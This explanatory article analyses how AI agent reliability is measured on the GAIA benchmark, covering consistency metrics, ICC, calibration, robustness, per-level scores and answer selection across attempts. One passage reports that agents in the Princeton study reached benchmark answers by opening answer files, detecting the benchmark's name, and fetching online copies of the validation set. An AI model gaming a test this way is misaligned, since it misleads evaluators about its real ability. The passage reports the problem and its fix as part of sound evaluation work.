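The agent's outcome consistency is the average of its scores on all questions. Each score is based on the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that pass. This variance is never more than 0.25, so dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1, equal to (2p − 1)². One failure in five attempts lowers a question's score from 1 to 0.36.

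A model gets the same outcome consistency for always failing a question as for always solving it. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy (pass@1) of 12.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash has 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. Haiku would get these scores if it always solved 8% of the questions, solved another 25% once in five attempts and never solved the other 67%. Gemini would get them if it always solved 59%, missed another 25% once in five attempts and never solved the other 16%.

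Outcome consistency is easier to interpret as the chance that two attempts at the same question disagree, with one right and the other wrong. Five attempts make ten pairs. If four attempts succeeded, four of the ten pairs disagree. In general, the share of pairs that disagree is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency). Pass@3 minus pass^3, which is 3p(1 − p) for each question, is 1.5 times that share, because the chance of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). The last three columns below follow from the published scores:

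| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Pairs that disagree | Pairs that would disagree if all questions were equally hard | Pass@3 minus pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 10% | 22% | 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 17% | 50% | 25 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 17% | 50% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.5% | 0.84 | 10% | 43% | 15 points |
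| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 26% | 44% | 39 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 11% | 36% | 16 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.3% | 0.84 | 10% | 39% | 15 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 25% | 47% | 38 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 10% | 33% | 15 points |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are less than six points apart in accuracy. But if asked the same question twice, GPT-5.5 would give one right and one wrong answer about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth of the time for Opus 4.5.

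This metric depends partly on accuracy, although the paper describes its metrics as independent of it. Over five runs, an agent with 12.9% accuracy cannot score below about 0.59, because it has too few successes for its attempts to disagree much. At 50% accuracy, the lowest possible score is 0.04. The fifth column of the table adjusts for this by comparing how often an agent's attempts disagreed with how often they would have if every question had been equally hard for it. The result is about 44% for Haiku and 30% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so Gemini is more consistent by this measure. Opus 4.5 is the most consistent of the nine (23%) and GPT-5.2 the least (59%).

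The outcome consistency score also depends on the number of runs, because a few runs often agree by chance. An agent that would score 0.80 over a very large number of runs scores 0.84 on average over five and 0.87 over three. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs therefore aren't directly comparable.

### What changed in the final version

The first version of the paper had a mistake in its outcome consistency formula. The formula divided a question's variance by the largest variance possible at that question's success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. For pass/fail results, a success rate of p fixes the variance at p(1 − p), so the two variances are equal. The team had also used the sample variance, which is 1.25 times as large for five runs. Every question with mixed results therefore came out at 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0, so a question with four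 successes out of five scored the same as one with three.

Four readers reported the problem, which Princeton attributes to the factor of 1.25. Removing that factor alone would not have fixed it, because the ratio would have been exactly 1 and the score still 0. The new formula works because it divides by the fixed maximum of 0.25. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, but those figures are now obsolete. The corrected scores on GAIA run from 0.58 to 0.84.

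The team also found three ways agents could get at GAIA's answers. Each question was stored in the same file as its answer, in a folder the agent could open. The paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which test it was taking. In many cases, the agent went straight to an online copy of the validation set. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked the common sites that host copies.

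Other bugs had made the agents look worse. For example, a missing software import caused them to fail every question with an Excel file. A bug like that lowers accuracy but can raise outcome consistency, because a question that an agent fails every time gets a perfect consistency score.

### Actions and costs

The study also checks whether an agent works in the same way each time. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. Another compares the order of the actions, based on the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose an agent searches, reads and calculates in one run, and reads, searches and calculates in the next. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. The order differs by two changes out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

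All 15 agents scored higher on the mix of actions (0.71 to 0.90) than on their order (0.53 to 0.79), and GPT-5.5 was lowest on both. The team calls this pattern "what but not when" and takes it as a sign of unstable planning. But order may not matter for a GAIA question, because two facts that an agent has to combine may be just as easy to find in either order.

Agents' resource use, meaning money, time and calls to the model, also varies a good deal. Its score is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of an agent's resource use divided by the average. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 62% of the average. The two Claude Opus models scored 0.77, or about 26%.

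### Rewordings, tool faults and changed formats

Robustness is the accuracy under altered conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 60% of the questions normally and 48% under altered conditions scores 0.8.

Rewording the questions lowered accuracy the most. GPT-4o rewrote each question five times in the style of a hurried person, with typos, abbreviations and fragments. One of the paper's examples is "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" Models kept between 66% (Claude 3 Haiku) and 100% of their original accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 kept 77%, falling from 68.5% to about 53%, and Opus 4.7 kept 96%.

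The rewording itself may have caused some of this loss. GAIA questions often depend on an exact date or answer format, and GPT-4o may have blurred some of these details. It was told to keep all the information, but the only check the paper describes removes stray formatting and rewordings of under ten characters. The team generated the rewordings once and reused them, so a damaged question would have lowered every model's score. The differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the size of the drop.

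Tool faults had little effect, with 14 of the 15 agents scoring at least 0.95. But the test seems to have been mild, so these scores are weak evidence that agents can cope with tools that fail often. The software picked 20% of calls for a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. According to the paper's pseudocode, it then retried each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls would have returned a fault to the agent.

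The exception was GPT-5.2, which scored 0.62. This low score is hard to explain if so few calls failed. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page also gives it a perfect 1.00 for handling faults on the customer service tasks of τ-bench. Changing the format of dates, numbers and search results also did little harm on GAIA, with scores from 0.91 to 1.00. The team acknowledges that its tests cover only some of the changes agents meet in practice.

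### Whether an agent knows when it is wrong

After each attempt, the agent reviewed its own record and rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. The study derives two main scores from these ratings.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The researchers group answers by stated confidence, measure the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and subtract the average difference from 1. If the average confidence in a group is 90% and 55% of the answers are correct, the difference for that group is 35 percentage points.

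Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5. An agent that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

| Model | Released | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Overall reliability |
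|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
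| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Calibration has mostly improved, and Opus 4.5 is close to perfectly calibrated. Opus 4.7 scores lower because it is the only model that consistently underestimates its chance of success.

By contrast, discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, has worsened. Each of the four 2026 models scores lower than its predecessor from the same company. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows the largest fall, from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer model gets far more questions right, but its discrimination is barely better than chance. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate model in the study, scores higher, at 0.73.

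A strong agent's discrimination score is noisier because the agent makes few errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash gets about 34 questions wrong per run, so a score from one run is uncertain by roughly 0.05 in either direction. The small declines of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance, but the declines of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.7 probably are not.

The study's overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An agent with accuracy a that always reported a as its confidence would score 1 − a(1 − a). Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 79% accuracy, would score 0.84 this way, compared with its actual score of 0.80. Of the nine models above, only Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 clearly beat this strategy, though it requires knowing an agent's average accuracy in advance.

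### Two years of higher accuracy

The study's main conclusion is that reliability on GAIA showed "barely any improvement" over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability on τ-bench improved moderately. Individual models show the same contrast. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

The GAIA scores support a weaker version of that conclusion. Claude Opus 4.7 is five points more accurate than Opus 4.5 but no more reliable. But Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.84 for overall reliability, up from 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash about a year earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 0.79, up from 0.72 for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, though more than half of that difference comes from GPT-5.2's strange result with tool faults.

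The trend is flat partly because weak agents score well on reliability. An agent with 25.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.82, equal to Gemini 3.1 Pro's and higher than GPT-5.5's. It gets full credit for questions it always fails, and its robustness is measured relative to its own low accuracy. If weak agents start near 0.8, stronger ones have little room to improve.

After allowing for accuracy, Gemini 3.5 Flash is only slightly more consistent than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supports the Princeton team's central claim that consistency has made little progress of its own. Attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed 34% as often as they would have if all questions had been equally hard for it, compared with 30% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rise in accuracy would by itself produce most of the drop in raw disagreement from 17% to 10%.

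The team also reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. For Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA, a simpler explanation is that it fails constantly.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability may be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt that progress will stay linear, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

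### Is reliability separate from capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that accuracy makes separate measures of reliability unnecessary only when it reaches 100%, because a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent. Below that, agents with similar accuracy can still differ in consistency, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.5 do. This difference matters because developers can find and work around failures that always fall on the same questions.

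The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, because there is less room for inconsistency. At 79% accuracy, two attempts can disagree at most about a third of the time, and at 99% at most 2% of the time. Whether 2% is tolerable depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent working unsupervised on high-stakes tasks needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before its reliability stops mattering, and they do not believe that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. GAIA could not show whether an agent had reached it. In 825 attempts, an agent with 99.9% accuracy would fail less than once on average, and errors in the answer key would affect its score far more than its own failures.

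Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool, for example, should produce different ideas each time. According to the paper, developers can leave out or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. Each GAIA question has one right answer, so there is no reason to want varied answers from an agent that can already find it. Varied methods, however, may raise an agent's pass@3 while lowering its scores for consistent actions.

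Testing with only one scaffold is a more serious limitation. GPT-5.2 scored 33.2% here, but *Agent KB* reports that the older GPT-4.1 scored 55.2% on a single attempt at the same questions using Hugging Face's smolagents. The marking rules differed slightly, but a 22-point gap suggests that the Princeton scaffold suited GPT-5.2 badly. The model's low consistency may therefore result from its pairing with this scaffold rather than from the model itself. The team acknowledges that other scaffolds could give quite different results and plans to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

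The team also warns that testing at temperature 0 may overstate how reliable agents are at the higher temperatures that sometimes maximise accuracy. This seems a smaller problem, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that their coding agents were no steadier at temperature 0. But the reasoning models kept their default settings, so the study does not compare all 15 models under the same conditions.

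The overall reliability score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, though Rabanser and colleagues say other weightings would be reasonable. They left safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster, and safety violations were rare on GAIA anyway. They chose their metrics before running the experiments so that a hunch about slow progress could not influence the choice.

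The choice of weights matters most at the top of the table. Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 0.85, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Opus 4.7 at 0.84. If the consistency score counted only outcomes, not actions or costs, Gemini 3.5 Flash would pass Opus 4.5, 0.87 to 0.86. GPT-5.5 would stay far behind both at 0.78.

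## How reliability changes across the three difficulty levels

An overall GAIA score counts every question equally, so each level's weight depends on how many questions it has. *Agent KB* states that its score is an unweighted average over all 165 validation questions. Two agents can therefore have the same total but different results at each level. JoyAgent-JDGenie and Leni (after its correction) both answered 124 of the 165 questions correctly, or 75.2%. JoyAgent got 46, 67 and 11 right at Levels 1, 2 and 3, while Leni got 44, 65 and 15, so JoyAgent's Level 3 accuracy was 42% and Leni's was 58%.

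| Question set | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | One Level 3 question, in the Level 3 score | One question, in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set (165) | 32% | 52% | 16% | 3.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Text-only subset (103) | 38% | 50% | 12% | 8.3 points | 1.0 points |
| Test set (301) | 31% | 53% | 16% | 2.0 points | 0.3 points |

Level 2 questions carry about half the weight in every overall score. An agent that failed every Level 3 question could still score 84% on the validation set and 88% on the text-only subset.

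The mix of difficulty levels can even change which agent is ahead. *Don't Lose the Thread* compares its small agent, after reinforcement learning, with CK-Pro-8B, a similarly sized agent. CK-Pro leads 43.7% to 42.8% on the text-only subset, but only because of Level 1, where it scores 56.4% and the paper's agent scores 46.2%. CK-Pro trails at Level 2 (42.3% to 45.7%) and Level 3 (8.3% to 19.8%). If both agents kept these level scores on the full validation set, which has relatively fewer Level 1 questions, CK-Pro would trail 41.5% to 41.8%. Neither lead means much, since CK-Pro's 8.3% at Level 3 represents a single correct answer.

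### Sixty-four attempts at every question

The most thorough measurement by level comes from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a December 2025 study by the search company You.com. The team ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 validation questions.

Three features of the setup affect the results. OpenAI's o4-mini marked the answers by judging whether each response contained the correct answer, which is looser than GAIA's official matching, and the team did not formally check whether its verdicts were stable. Attempts that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, which probably lowers scores most at Level 3, where human checkers were slowest. Web search is the only tool the team lists for these two models, so they may have been unable to answer some questions with attached files on any attempt.

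The team summarised consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure from psychology and medicine:

ICC = between-question variance / (between-question variance + within-question variance)

The between-question variance measures how much the agent's success probability differs between questions. The within-question variance is the average of p(1 − p), as before. An ICC of 1 means that each question gets the same result on every attempt. An ICC of 0 means that the agent has the same success probability on every question, so luck alone determines which ones it passes. The team follows a convention that rates values below 0.5 as poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate and higher values as good.

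| Level | GPT-4o accuracy | 95% interval | ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | 95% interval | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 22.7% | 14–31% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 50–74% | 0.774 |
| Level 2 | 23.2% | 16–31% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 45–63% | 0.745 |
| Level 3 | 6.6% | 1–12% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 28–60% | 0.629 |

The published interval for GPT-5 at Level 1, 53% to 72%, is too narrow. The study gives a between-question variance of 0.185 for these 53 questions, so the standard error is √(0.185/53), or 5.9 points, and the interval should extend about 12 points either side. The same calculation reproduces the other five intervals. The variance itself looks right, because for pass/fail results the between-question and within-question variances should add up to roughly accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and here the sum is 0.239 against an expected 0.235.

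The intervals are wide despite the 64 attempts because extra attempts don't add questions. GPT-5's accuracy falls by 18 points from Level 1 to Level 3, which is less than two standard errors.

### What a low ICC means

The You.com team concludes from the ICC of 0.304 that single-run results for GPT-4o at Level 3 are "essentially unreliable". The variances behind that number suggest something else. Rearranging the formula gives:

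within-question variance = between-question variance × (1 − ICC) / ICC

Twice this variance is the chance that one of two attempts at the same question succeeds and the other fails. Dividing the variance by the accuracy and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that a second attempt succeeds if the first one did.

| Model and level | Within-question variance | Two attempts disagree | A success repeats |
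|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Level 1 | 0.078 | 16% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, Level 2 | 0.061 | 12% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, Level 3 | 0.044 | 9% | 34% |
| GPT-5, Level 1 | 0.054 | 11% | 91% |
| GPT-5, Level 2 | 0.064 | 13% | 88% |
| GPT-5, Level 3 | 0.094 | 19% | 79% |

As the questions get harder, GPT-4o's results become more uniform, while GPT-5's become less so. GPT-4o at Level 3 has both the lowest ICC and the lowest rate of disagreement in the study, because it nearly always fails. When an agent fails almost every question, its chance of success can't vary much between questions, which tends to keep the ICC low. An agent with a 5% chance on every question would have an ICC of 0, although two attempts at the same question would agree about 90% of the time.

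Over all 165 questions, two attempts disagree about 13% of the time for both models, so a single consistency score would hide their opposite trends across the difficulty levels.

The ICC does, however, reflect a real difference in how often the models repeat a success on Level 3 questions. If GPT-4o solves one once, it has only about a one in three chance of solving it again, compared with about four in five for GPT-5.

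The ICC also helps separate the effect of accuracy from other sources of disagreement between attempts. The within-question variance is approximately accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (1 − ICC). For GPT-5, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) barely changes between levels, from 0.23 to 0.25, so nearly all of the increase in disagreement comes from the lower ICC. GPT-5 seems less consistent on hard questions, although some of this could be chance because Level 3 has only 26 questions. For GPT-4o, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) falls by about two thirds, which outweighs the effect of the lower ICC. The factor 1 − ICC is the same adjustment for accuracy that the previous section applied to Princeton's models, so the 30% result for Gemini 3.5 Flash corresponds to an ICC of about 0.70.

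Researchers in other fields know that the ICC depends on the sample. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that researchers can raise it either by reducing measurement error or by choosing participants who differ more, for example in age. Similarly, adding some easy questions to Level 3 would raise GPT-4o's ICC without changing its performance on the existing questions.

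For this reason, the You.com team's rule that "accuracy improvements are only trustworthy if ICC also improves" is wrong. Suppose an agent always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, so its accuracy is 50% and its ICC is 1. A new version still always solves the first half and now solves each of the others 80% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 90% and it does no worse on any question, but its ICC drops to 0.11.

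The rule is also unnecessary for the GAIA results. At Level 3, GPT-4o's interval ends at 12% and GPT-5's begins at 28%, which is good evidence of a real improvement regardless of any change in the ICC.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC differently, as the share of variance that comes from differences between agent configurations. This measures how well a benchmark can tell configurations apart, whereas the You.com version measures how well one attempt can tell hard questions from easy ones. A low ICC in the You.com version therefore doesn't mean that the benchmark is bad at comparing agents.

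The two studies also estimate the between-question (or between-configuration) variance differently, which matters when attempts are few. The You.com team calculates it from each question's average result. With few attempts, luck affects those averages a lot and makes the questions look more different than they are. The team's ICC estimate for GPT-4o at Level 3 falls from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64, so it recommends at least 32 attempts for complex tasks. But luck in the averages would by itself produce an estimate of about 0.35 at eight attempts, so most of the decline comes from a bias that a better formula can remove. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses a corrected estimate, which would give about the right ICC on average from a handful of attempts, though any single estimate would still be noisy.

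### Consistency can rise or fall with difficulty

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports that, in tests of 15 models, outcome consistency typically rose or fell steadily from Level 1 to Level 3, depending on the model. The paper suggests that it rises for some models because they fail the hard questions every time. One might have expected agents to be least consistent at Level 2, the paper notes, because questions there are neither easy nor hopeless.

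In the You.com results, GPT-4o's outcome consistency (1 minus four times the within-question variance) rises from 0.69 at Level 1 to 0.76 at Level 2 and 0.83 at Level 3. GPT-5's falls from 0.78 to 0.74 to 0.62 over the same levels.

Consistency can fall or rise with difficulty because results vary most on questions that an agent has a 50% chance of solving. As questions get harder, a strong agent's chance of success falls from near certainty towards 50%, which makes its results less consistent, while a weak agent's chance falls from around 50% towards zero, which makes its results more consistent. An agent would be least consistent on Level 2 only if its chances of success were closest to 50% there.

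Other aspects of reliability follow the levels less closely. For most of the models the Princeton team tested, cost, time and number of calls varied more from run to run on harder questions. The Gemini models and many of the Claude models also took many more actions at Levels 2 and 3, which the team calls a "try harder" strategy. On average, the models' confidence matched their results slightly less well as difficulty rose. Robustness to tool faults and changed formats was not clearly related to difficulty, so a developer can't assume that all of an agent's weaknesses get worse on harder questions.

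### Eight runs with twelve Level 3 questions

*Don't Lose the Thread* gives the full spread of eight runs at each level for its two trained versions of Qwen3-8B on the text-only subset.

| Version | Score | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples | Mean ± standard deviation | 47.1 ± 4.1% | 43.5 ± 4.5% | 15.6 ± 9.4% |
| Trained on examples | Best run | 53.8% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
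| Trained on examples | Worst run | 41.0% | 38.5% | 8.3% |
| Trained on examples | Majority vote | 51.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Trained on examples | Pass@8 | 74.4% | 78.9% | 33.3% |
| With reinforcement learning | Mean ± standard deviation | 46.2 ± 3.9% | 45.7 ± 3.7% | 19.8 ± 9.9% |
| With reinforcement learning | Best run | 51.3% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| With reinforcement learning | Worst run | 41.0% | 42.3% | 0.0% |
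| With reinforcement learning | Majority vote | 48.7% | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| With reinforcement learning | Pass@8 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 33.3% |

A developer who ran the second version once could have published a Level 3 score of 0% or 33%. The small number of questions explains most of the large spread at this level, although the researchers attribute it to long tasks, where small early differences can lead to different outcomes. A standard deviation of 9.4 points is about one question out of 12. With 52 questions, as at Level 2, it would shrink to 9.4 × √(12/52), or 4.5 points, which matches the Level 2 figure. The same adjustment gives 4.8 points for the version with reinforcement learning, compared with 3.7 at Level 2.

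On pass@8, each version solved only four of the 12 Level 3 questions, and its best single run solved all four. It failed all 64 attempts at the other eight. On the four solvable questions, the version trained on examples succeeded in 15 of 32 attempts and the version with reinforcement learning in 19. The mean of 15.6% for the version trained on examples therefore combines success about half the time on four questions with no success on the other eight.

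Retries helped least at Level 3. For the version trained on examples, pass@8 was 27 points above pass@1 at Level 1, 35 at Level 2 and 18 at Level 3.

The researchers say that reinforcement learning helped most on the harder levels, with gains of 2.2 points at Level 2 and 4.2 at Level 3. The Level 3 gain is four extra successes in 96 attempts, which is smaller than its standard error of about 4.8 points. Another of their experiments also shows that a difference this small is weak evidence of improvement. A version trained on a random 55% of the examples scored higher at Level 3 than the version trained on all of them (17.7% to 15.6%), although it scored five points lower overall. The researchers describe their Level 3 numbers as evidence of a direction rather than exact estimates.

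### The levels also depend on the scaffold

GAIA's levels reflect the steps and tools that human annotators used, and the best agents' scores no longer drop clearly at every higher level. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models with three scaffolds on the 139 validation questions at Levels 1 and 2, with three attempts per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a scaffold that writes a plan before acting, scored 84.3% at Level 1 and 86.0% at Level 2. The difference is well within chance, and the scores give no sign that Level 2 was harder.

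Claude Opus 4.7's score at Level 2 depended heavily on the scaffold. With ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, it scored 83% at Level 1 and 56% at Level 2. With a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, it scored 84% at Level 2. At Level 1, the best and worst scaffolds were only three points apart. (The comparisons between scaffolds leave out attempts affected by a software bug.) With the different scaffold, Opus didn't have the trouble with longer tasks that the ReAct results alone would suggest. Starace warns that ReAct also had different web tools, so the loop may not be responsible for the whole difference.

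The leading entry on the test set in mid-July 2026 scored 92% at Level 2 and 90% at Level 3. Of its 20 failures, 13 were at Level 2, because that level has the most questions. For agents this strong, a list of the failed questions may be more informative than the level scores.

### What to report for each level

A report should give the number of questions at each level, the number of correct answers, an interval and pass^k. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* provides the first three for Leni:

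| Level | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 44 of 53 | 83.0% | 70.8–90.8% |
| Level 2 | 65 of 86 | 75.6% | 65.5–83.4% |
| Level 3 | 15 of 26 | 57.7% | 38.9–74.5% |

The Level 3 interval is 36 points wide and easily includes JoyAgent's 42%, so Leni's four-question lead there could be luck.

Even with several attempts per question, the interval should depend mainly on the number of questions. Treating three attempts at each of 26 questions as if they were 78 independent results makes the interval too narrow. Starace avoids this by repeatedly drawing a random sample of questions and keeping all the attempts at each one together.

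The easiest way to report pass^3 is to state how many questions the agent solved zero, one, two and three times in three runs. Suppose the counts for the 26 Level 3 questions are 8, 3, 5 and 10. Then pass@1 is 55%, pass@3 is 69% and pass^3 is 38%. Readers can use each level's four counts to calculate the ICC and every other score in this section except the best run, the worst run and majority vote.

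The difference between levels can look larger under pass^k than under pass@1. Pass^2, the chance of two successes in a row, equals pass@1 minus the within-question variance. For GPT-5 in the You.com study, this gives 57% at Level 1, 48% at Level 2 and 35% at Level 3. Pass^2 therefore falls by 22 points from Level 1 to Level 3, while pass@1 falls by 18.

The counting rule must be the same at every level, but Leni's withdrawn score used different rules for different levels. Choosing the best run separately for each level causes a similar problem. For the Qwen agent trained with reinforcement learning, the best results at the three levels add up to 51 of 103 questions, or 49.5%, but its best single run scored 45.6%.

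Level scores also make it easier to compare results from different question sets. JoyAgent scored 75.2% on the validation set, but its level scores would average 77.1% with the text-only subset's mix of levels, so another agent that scored 77% on the subset would not necessarily be better.

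## When extra attempts improve the answer a user receives

A GAIA user has no answer key, so after running an agent three times, they still need a way to choose among the answers. A method that picks one of the three fails when all of them are wrong, and may pick a wrong one when only some are right. Pass@3 is therefore the highest score any such method can reach. Picking at random scores the same as pass@1 on average, and a bad method can score lower.

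Programmers can sometimes get the full benefit of extra attempts, because unit tests reject the wrong programs if the tests are thorough enough. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) studies similar tasks, where a program can score any proposed solution and the user therefore receives the best one. In its worked example with five runs, the average score is 5.4, the expected best of two runs is 7.1, and the best of all five is 9.

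Without tests to check its programs, a model may choose a wrong solution even when it has also written a correct one. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model wrote eight solutions to each competitive programming problem and judged them itself. At least one of the eight was correct about 54% of the time. The model chose a correct solution about 43% of the time when it judged each one once, and about 48% when it judged each one eight times.

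On GAIA, some answers are much easier to check than others. For the clinical trial question, a user can look up the enrolment figure on the registry page. For the astronaut question, one search can confirm how many minutes White spent in space. But to confirm that nobody else in the group spent less, the user has to look up every member.

### Majority vote

To find the most frequent answer, a program first has to put all the answers in a common format, so that "5,876" and "5876" count as the same. If all three answers differ, it has to pick one some other way, for example at random. GAIA's short answers suit this kind of voting. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that voting does not extend easily to open-ended tasks, where answers are too varied to match.

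Suppose an agent answers the clinical trial question, whose correct answer is 90, with 90, 90 and 100. The majority vote is 90, which is correct. If the agent instead tends to confuse the planned enrolment with the actual one, it might answer 100, 100 and 90, and the majority vote would be 100, which is wrong. Both cases have the pattern A, A, B, and pass@3 counts both as successes. In the second case, more attempts would make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

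How much a vote of three helps depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right. If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the vote succeeds when at least two attempts are right:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p)

If the wrong answers are always different and ties are broken at random, the vote also has a one in three chance of success when exactly one attempt is right. Its total probability of success is then p + p²(1 − p).

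| Pass@1 (p) | Vote of three, wrong answers identical | Vote of three, wrong answers all different | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 48.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 49.6% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 74.4% | 93.6% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 92.8% | 99.2% |

When wrong answers match, voting helps on questions the agent usually gets right and hurts on the rest. Even when they never match, voting closes only about a ninth of the gap between pass@1 and pass@3 on questions the agent gets right 20% of the time, compared with two thirds on questions it gets right 80% of the time.

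The best-known GAIA result from voting is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the February 2025 launch post for its web research agent, lists a single-attempt score and a consensus score over 64 attempts:

| Level | Pass@1 | Consensus of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 74.29% | 78.66% | 4.4 points |
| Level 2 | 69.06% | 73.21% | 4.2 points |
| Level 3 | 47.60% | 58.03% | 10.4 points |
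| Overall | 67.36% | 72.57% | 5.2 points |

The overall scores match the level scores weighted by the number of questions at each level of the 165-question validation set, so the overall gain is between eight and nine questions. The large gain at Level 3 is fewer than three questions.

A vote over 64 attempts almost always selects the answer the agent is most likely to give. Deep Research's most likely answer was therefore wrong on roughly 27% of the questions, and more votes would have added little. OpenAI did not publish pass@64, so it is unclear how often a correct answer appeared among the 64 attempts but lost the vote.

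### Choosing by confidence or by checking

A program can also ask the agent how confident it is in each answer and submit the one with the highest rating. This can select a correct answer that only a minority of attempts gave. If the agent answers 100 with confidence 40, 100 again with confidence 30, and 90 with confidence 95, a simple vote picks 100 but the confidence rule picks 90. Weighted voting, which adds up the confidence ratings for each answer, also picks 90, by 95 to 70.

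The method works only if the agent tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones to the same question. Princeton's discrimination scores, which were as low as 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, also compare answers to different questions. An agent could therefore score well just by recognising which questions are hard, which would not help it choose among three answers to one question.

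A third approach is to check each answer against evidence. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FineVerify*, do this in three steps:

1. The model splits the question into separate requirements. One GAIA question asks for the first name of the only winner of the Malko Competition after 1977, in the 20th century, whose recorded nationality is a country that no longer exists. The requirements would include the competition, the dates and the nationality.
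2. For each proposed answer, the model searches for evidence and labels every requirement as supported, contradicted or not found.
3. The answer's score is the share of requirements with support. The program stops as soon as an answer reaches 100%. Otherwise it submits the highest-scoring answer after four attempts.

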